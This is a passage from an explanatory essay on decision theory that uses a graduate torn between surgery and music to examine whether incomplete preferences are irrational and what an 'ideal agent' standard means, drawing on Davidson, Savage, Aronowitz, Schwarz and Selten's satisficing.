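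Yuan objects to any use of utility functions in human ethics, arguing that they are at best an occasionally useful metaphor, and that at worst people become convinced they know their own utility function and do bizarre things because of it. Yuan also says that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on hidden, unrealistic assumptions, such as that people know exact probabilities and can calculate utilities in time to act on them. One commenter correctly replied that the theorem does not require anyone to do this calculation. Another said that any consistent preferences that respect probability must have the structure of a utility function, but this is true only if the preferences are also complete, and reflection may not make them complete.

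Another example in the same debate was a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in a relationship. One commenter suggested asking him whether he is happy to keep changing. If he is, he may like variety. If not, he may want both intimacy and freedom all the time, and notice only the one he lacks. Reflection would then help him understand his goals, and he might look for a relationship that gives him more freedom. If he could not find one, he would still have to decide how much freedom to give up for intimacy, and he might not know.

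People may also reach different answers depending on how they reflect. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions affects what people say about their values.

A defender can reply that these people had not reflected for long enough. We could test this by giving people the same arguments in different orders and checking whether their answers become more alike as they keep reflecting. If they do, we can reasonably say that each person was getting closer to a settled view, although it could still have gaps. If they do not, a person may have several possible utility functions on reflection, and which one she reaches will depend on where she starts. The claim that she has only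 one would become untestable if we counted her reflection as complete only once it had produced a single function.

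## What it means to say the theory is about an ideal agent

Many decision theorists accept that real people are inconsistent, but reply that the theory is about an ideal agent, whom crazy88 describes as perfectly rational and having infinite computing power. The ideal agent can be understood as a standard for people to meet, a simplified model of how they behave, an assumption we need in order to understand them, or just anyone who satisfies the axioms. The graduate's preferential gap is a fault only if the ideal agent is a standard for people to meet.

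### A standard for people to meet

If the ideal agent does what we all ought to do, then people who violate the axioms are making a mistake, and their violations are not evidence against the theory. Savage took this view of his own answers to Allais's choice problems, which violated his axioms. To challenge the theory, we need an example of someone who violates an axiom without making a mistake.

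In an example from Bales and colleagues, your mother is gardening in a valley that is about to flood, and your father is picking mushrooms in the path of an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If your mother had to die, you would rather have the counselling than not, but this doesn't help you decide whom to save. With complete preferences, you would have to prefer saving one parent or else choose based on the counselling. The same thing happens with trivial choices, where we have less reason to distrust our intuitions. Someone with no preference between a picnic and bowling may still have none after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

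Bales and colleagues also argue from the limits of human minds:

1. A person can perform only a finite number of computations in a lifetime, and can hold only a finite number of things in mind.
2. Our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes.
3. Completeness requires preferences over all of these outcomes, and keeping the preferences coherent would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power.
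4. A theory for finite agents cannot require the impossible, because "ought" implies "can". A bystander has no duty to lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man.
5. So decision theory has to change.

Even a finite number of possibilities can be too many to consider. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of a week with 300 decisions, each between two options. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to plan such a week, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

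However, a short rule can produce any number of preferences. Someone who always prefers more money to less has a preference between any two sums, without having considered each pair. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, describes a robot that cares about 20 features of the world, which can be present or absent in about a million combinations. If each feature contributes to the total value independently of the others, the robot needs only 40 stored numbers to rank every combination. An agent with fixed rates of exchange between its goals can therefore easily store complete preferences over outcomes. The graduate has no such rates, and more memory would not provide them.

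The argument also does not justify her lack of a preference between two careers that she has compared for months. She cannot consider every pair of outcomes, but she can consider this pair, and she could toss a coin and commit herself to the result. The limits of her mind are a good reason to reject the demand that she already have a preference between every two options, but a weaker reason to reject the demand that she form one when she has to choose. Jeffrey makes neither demand, since he requires only that the missing preferences could be filled in coherently.

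A defender of completeness can also deny that "ought" implies "can". The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that some standards exceed normal human limits. If a mother cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime, her evidence may still support believing that he is guilty. Consistency of belief may be another such standard. Christopher Cherniak pointed out that a very fast computer would need 20 billion years to check even 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency, because they can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations. Inconsistent beliefs still include at least one falsehood, whether or not anyone can find it.

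In both examples, people who fall short of the standard overlook something, the son's guilt in one and a false belief in the other. It is less clear what the graduate overlooks. If one career is better, she may be failing to see that. If neither is better, she has overlooked nothing, and the defender needs another reason, such as the money pumps, to call the gap in her preferences a fault.

### A simplified model of behaviour

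Physicists often start with a frictionless plane and add friction later. The sociologist Max Weber recommended studying people in a similar way. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, we first work out how the traders would have acted if they had been rational, and then look for the emotions that made them act differently.

Lee (2010) argues in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* that the philosopher Donald Davidson began with this approach. In the 1950s, Davidson and Patrick Suppes ran experiments on choice under uncertainty. A person's choices alone do not show both what she believes and what she wants, as with the farmer who bet on rain.

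To get around this, Davidson and Suppes used a method of Frank Ramsey's. They looked for an event E such that a person was indifferent between winning $11 if E happened and winning $11 if it did not. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that E is as likely as not. Suppose she is also indifferent between a gamble that pays x if E happens and y if it does not, and a gamble that pays w if E happens and z if it does not. Since both events have a probability of one half, it follows that

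u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z), and so u(x) − u(z) = u(w) − u(y).

The step from z to x is therefore worth as much to her as the step from y to w. The experimenters could repeat this with other sums to build a utility scale, and then use it to measure how likely she thought other events were.

Davidson and Suppes accepted that false predictions would count against their assumptions. In a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson found that people's choices became steadily more consistent over six sessions, although they received no rewards or feedback. A theory with fixed preferences could not predict this, and Davidson gave up experimental psychology. Lee thinks he gave up too soon, because a simplification can be useful even if it does not fit every decision.

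A preferential gap is not a fault on this approach, but it can make the model's predictions wrong. Davidson and Suppes counted a person as indifferent between two options if she chose each on different occasions. If the graduate chose surgery on Monday and the orchestra on Tuesday, the model would wrongly predict that an extra five hundred dollars a year is enough to make her choose the orchestra.

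Such errors can be large. In the earlier example of law and music, a model that gives equal weight to pay and fulfilment predicts that the graduate will choose law once its pay score exceeds 8, but her gap remains until the score reaches 14⅔. We could improve the model by replacing the single weight with a range, much as a physicist adds friction. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. If they would not revise the ideal to fit people better, they are using it as a standard and cannot defend it by comparing it to a frictionless plane.

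More psychological alternatives to expected utility also simplify. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that several of them also involve mental processes too demanding for real people. If Moscati is right, we should not prefer such a theory just because it sounds more realistic.

### An assumption we need to understand people

Davidson later thought that we cannot attribute beliefs and desires to someone unless we assume that she is roughly rational, and David Lewis held a similar view. We work out people's attitudes by asking which ones would make sense of what they do. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, concludes that the assumption of rationality is a norm we have to apply before we can see someone as an agent, rather than an empirical claim or a useful fiction.

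Davidson compared the assumption to those we make in measuring weight. It is hard to describe an experiment that would convince us that A was heavier than B, B than C, and C than A. He thought it was almost as hard to say what would convince us that a man had cyclic preferences at a single moment, rather than that he had changed his mind.

This view would be hard to defend if we could confidently say what people believe and want while they violate the axioms. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the same options were described as a certain loss of 400 lives and a two-thirds chance of losing all 600, they tended to prefer the gamble. We can easily understand these people. They want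 to save lives, and the wording affects how they see the choice. Lee explains that Tversky and Kahneman could detect such reversals because they assumed people believed the stated probabilities. They did not need to infer those beliefs from choices, as Davidson and Suppes had.

Tiefensee replies that an agent can be irrational in some respects, but not in most. This is plausible, but it makes the assumption much weaker. Cherniak proposed that an agent need only do some of the things that make sense given her beliefs and desires, and sometimes remove an inconsistency from her beliefs. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like these may be too weak to describe an agent. For example, someone who corrected a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet this second condition. We may need a stricter condition, but none of this shows that an agent must satisfy all four axioms.

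We can understand someone with a preferential gap. The graduate's love of music explains why she practises, and her wish to be useful explains why she applied to study surgery. We do not need a rate of exchange between these goals to make sense of either action. If we took her to be indifferent between the careers, it would be harder to understand why the extra five hundred dollars did not settle her choice. In any case, the argument matters mainly to mentalists, since behaviourists such as Thoma do not treat the preferences in decision theory as states of mind that we have to interpret.

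### Anyone who satisfies the axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a conditional: if your preferences satisfy the axioms, then a utility function represents them. An "ideal agent" is then anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Experiments on people cannot refute the theorem, because only a mistake in the proof could.

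The theorem therefore has no consequences for what the graduate should choose, and it is no reason for her to complete her preferences. If her preferences satisfy the other axioms, Dubra and colleagues' theorem applies instead, and a set of utility functions can represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the decisiveness that completeness requires "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality".

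People can easily treat the theorem as grounds for criticism. Suppose a theorist dismisses the experiments by saying that expected utility theory is only mathematics, then calls the graduate irrational because she has no utility function. That criticism requires a separate argument that she should satisfy the axioms.

### Better reasoning or different goals?

An ideal agent might differ from us in how well it reasons or in what it wants. Most people could not find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds, even for £100, but an ideal agent would immediately answer "181 and 457". Schwarz's *Bounded Rationality* also considers two ideal chess players who care only about winning. They would know before the first move whether either of them could force a win, so one would resign or they would agree to a draw. An ideal shopper who wanted soap would never forget to buy it. In each case, unlimited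 memory and computing power would help people get what they already want.

Even an agent with these abilities can be a poor guide for people who lack them. Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to follow his theory fully, although the calculation might cost more than the prize. He suspected that no theory could account for the effort of thinking without running into paradox.

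Unlimited computing power would remove some preferential gaps, such as those caused by the complicated sums in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment. But some people in that experiment reported gaps even when the odds and payments were plain. Similarly, the graduate could calculate how many patients she would save as a surgeon and how many evenings of Brahms she would play in the orchestra, and still not know how much each should count. If we give her ideal version a fixed rate of exchange between them, we change what she cares about. She could reasonably ask why she should follow that version's preferences instead of her own.

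**A hidden ranking.** The ideal version might have a single ranking because the graduate has had one all along and cannot see it clearly. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, explains why this is hard to test. Suppose a diner slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always found worse than Xi'an noodles, and she now leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Aronowitz compares two explanations:

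- The diner has a fixed, consistent ranking but sees only noisy samples of it. The Xi'an noodles easily beat the Lanzhou noodles, which is a clue that they rank highly.
- She has no stored ranking. Her preferences are just her tendency to produce certain comparisons when she thinks about the menu. In the same way, balls that fall through rows of pegs can form a bell curve, although no part of the device contains a picture of one.

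Both explanations can use the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but they differ in how the diner is rational. In the first, she has consistent preferences that her choices do not always reflect, whereas in the second her choices do reflect her preferences, which need not be consistent.

We cannot decide whether a hidden ranking or a tendency better explains people's choices by asking which is closer to the ideal. An ideal agent has consistent preferences and always acts on them, and Aronowitz sees no principled way to say which of these matters more. Decision theory also defines an ideal agent only by what it would do in each situation, so the agent has no inner parts to compare with ours. Brain scans alone would not settle the question, because we would first need to agree on what counts as storing a preference. Aronowitz allows that extreme cases are easier. A hidden ranking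 better explains choices that are almost perfectly consistent, and a tendency better explains choices that vary wildly. But most people seem to fall in between.

Suppose surgery seems better to the graduate 60% of the times she imagines the two careers. If she has a hidden ranking, she probably prefers surgery, and thinking for longer would make her more confident of this. If she has only a tendency, thinking for longer would just confirm the 60%. She could adopt the more frequent answer as her preference, but that would resolve her conflict rather than show that she never had one. Davidson made a similar assumption when he took the option his subjects chose most often as their real preference, which made almost all the inconsistencies disappear.

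The graduate might instead have several equally good ideal versions, each with a different ranking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this worry to the idea that there may be no fastest possible marathon runner, only faster and faster ones. A version that put a weight of 0.4 on pay would choose music, and one that put a weight of 0.6 on it would choose law. Both respect every preference the graduate already has, so she has no reason to trust one over the other. If she followed only the preferences shared by the versions at every weight in her range, she would still have the gaps she started with.

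Finally, the ideal version might think perfectly clearly and still have the same gaps in its preferences. This seems the best description of the child with two parents in danger. The child knows what is at stake and understands that the counselling is a small benefit. A version of the child that chose on the basis of the counselling would care about its parents differently, but would not necessarily reason better.

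So an ideal version gives the graduate a definite answer only if she already has a hidden ranking or we add something to her goals. An ideal agent can also be indecisive when its preferences have no gaps. Alexander (2012), in *Why the angels cannot choose*, shows that one natural set of constraints forces an ideal agent to be indifferent among whole families of goods, so its preferences do not determine which of those goods to choose.

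### Why copying an ideal agent can go wrong

Even if we knew what an ideal agent would do, it might be a mistake to do the same. Morton (2005), in a review of Paul Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory*, warns that an ideal plan may start with a step we can take and continue with one that is too hard for us. Morton compares this to asking "what would Jesus do?", since Jesus could expose himself to temptations that the rest of us should avoid.

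Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses the example of someone who does not want to drink tonight but knows that she will want to if she goes to a bar. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking 0. An ideal agent would go to the bar and not drink. But if she has only a 20% chance of resisting, going to the bar is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her on average, so she should stay at home. She should go only if her chance of resisting is above 60%. She may still wish she had the ideal agent's self-control, but going to the bar will not give it to her.

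The same thing can happen to an agent with gaps in her preferences. Someone with complete and transitive preferences can accept any swap for something she does not like less, and then forget what she gave up. Each thing she holds is at least as good as the one before, so she never ends up worse off. If the traveller copies this policy, she may make both of the host's swaps and lose a dollar. Because her preferences are incomplete, she needs to remember what she has turned down, as Thornley's rule requires.

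*The End of Decision Theory* concludes, more generally, that the theory describes how idealised deciders choose in order to help explain what real people do. On this view, we should not try to be more like these deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us.

Copying an ideal agent's choices is also different from calculating expected utilities. As Schwarz points out, a musician who tried to calculate the value of every possible next note would probably ruin the performance. Habits and plans often produce better results for less effort, so someone trying to match the ideal agent's choices may have good reason not to think about expected utilities.

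### Advice for people who are not ideal

Working out what people should do, given their limits, is a separate task from setting a standard or describing how they behave, and philosophers call it prescriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the three tasks to ways of studying arithmetic. Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers, set the standard for a correct answer. A psychologist can describe how children add. A teacher needs both the standard and the description, but would not teach six-year-olds by reading them the axioms, and might teach adults differently.

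Decision theory may require us to ignore money we cannot get back, but psychologists find that people often don't. crazy88 mentions the prescriptive response of teaching people some basic microeconomics. A 1990 study found that this teaching made people less likely to let past costs influence their decisions.

Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain people's choices. Buchak mostly agrees, but rejects his further conclusion that decision theory therefore cannot do any of the three. A theory can be a good standard for assessing choices without being useful as advice. For example, we can criticise someone for overlooking an option even if she could not have included it in her deliberation.

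Weirich tried to turn the standard into advice by proposing that people with limited abilities should make a reasonable effort to correct their mistakes and then maximise expected utility. Morton doubts that most of us can reliably tell which mistakes we can correct, or what correcting them would require. Morton also questions whether good advice has to take the form of rules. We have useful principles for weighing evidence, but few philosophers think that rules can determine what we should believe.

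Weirich's proposal is also incomplete for the graduate, because she can correct her mistakes about salaries and working hours and still have no single expected utility to maximise. The economist Reinhard Selten developed an approach for people whose goals are hard to combine into one ranking. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough. In Selten's version, a person sets a minimum level for each goal and raises or lowers these levels depending on what is available.

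Suppose the graduate wants a score of at least 4 for both pay and fulfilment. Law scores 8 and 3, music 3 and 8, and teaching 5 and 5. Only teaching meets both targets, so she can choose it without deciding how much pay matters compared with fulfilment. But Levi's rule still forbids her to teach. Whether she should follow Selten's approach therefore depends partly on whether she ought to choose as though she had resolved the conflict.

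It also helps only if some career is good enough for both goals. If she wanted at least 6 for each, none of the three would qualify. She would then have to lower one of the levels, and choosing which one would require weighing pay against fulfilment after all.
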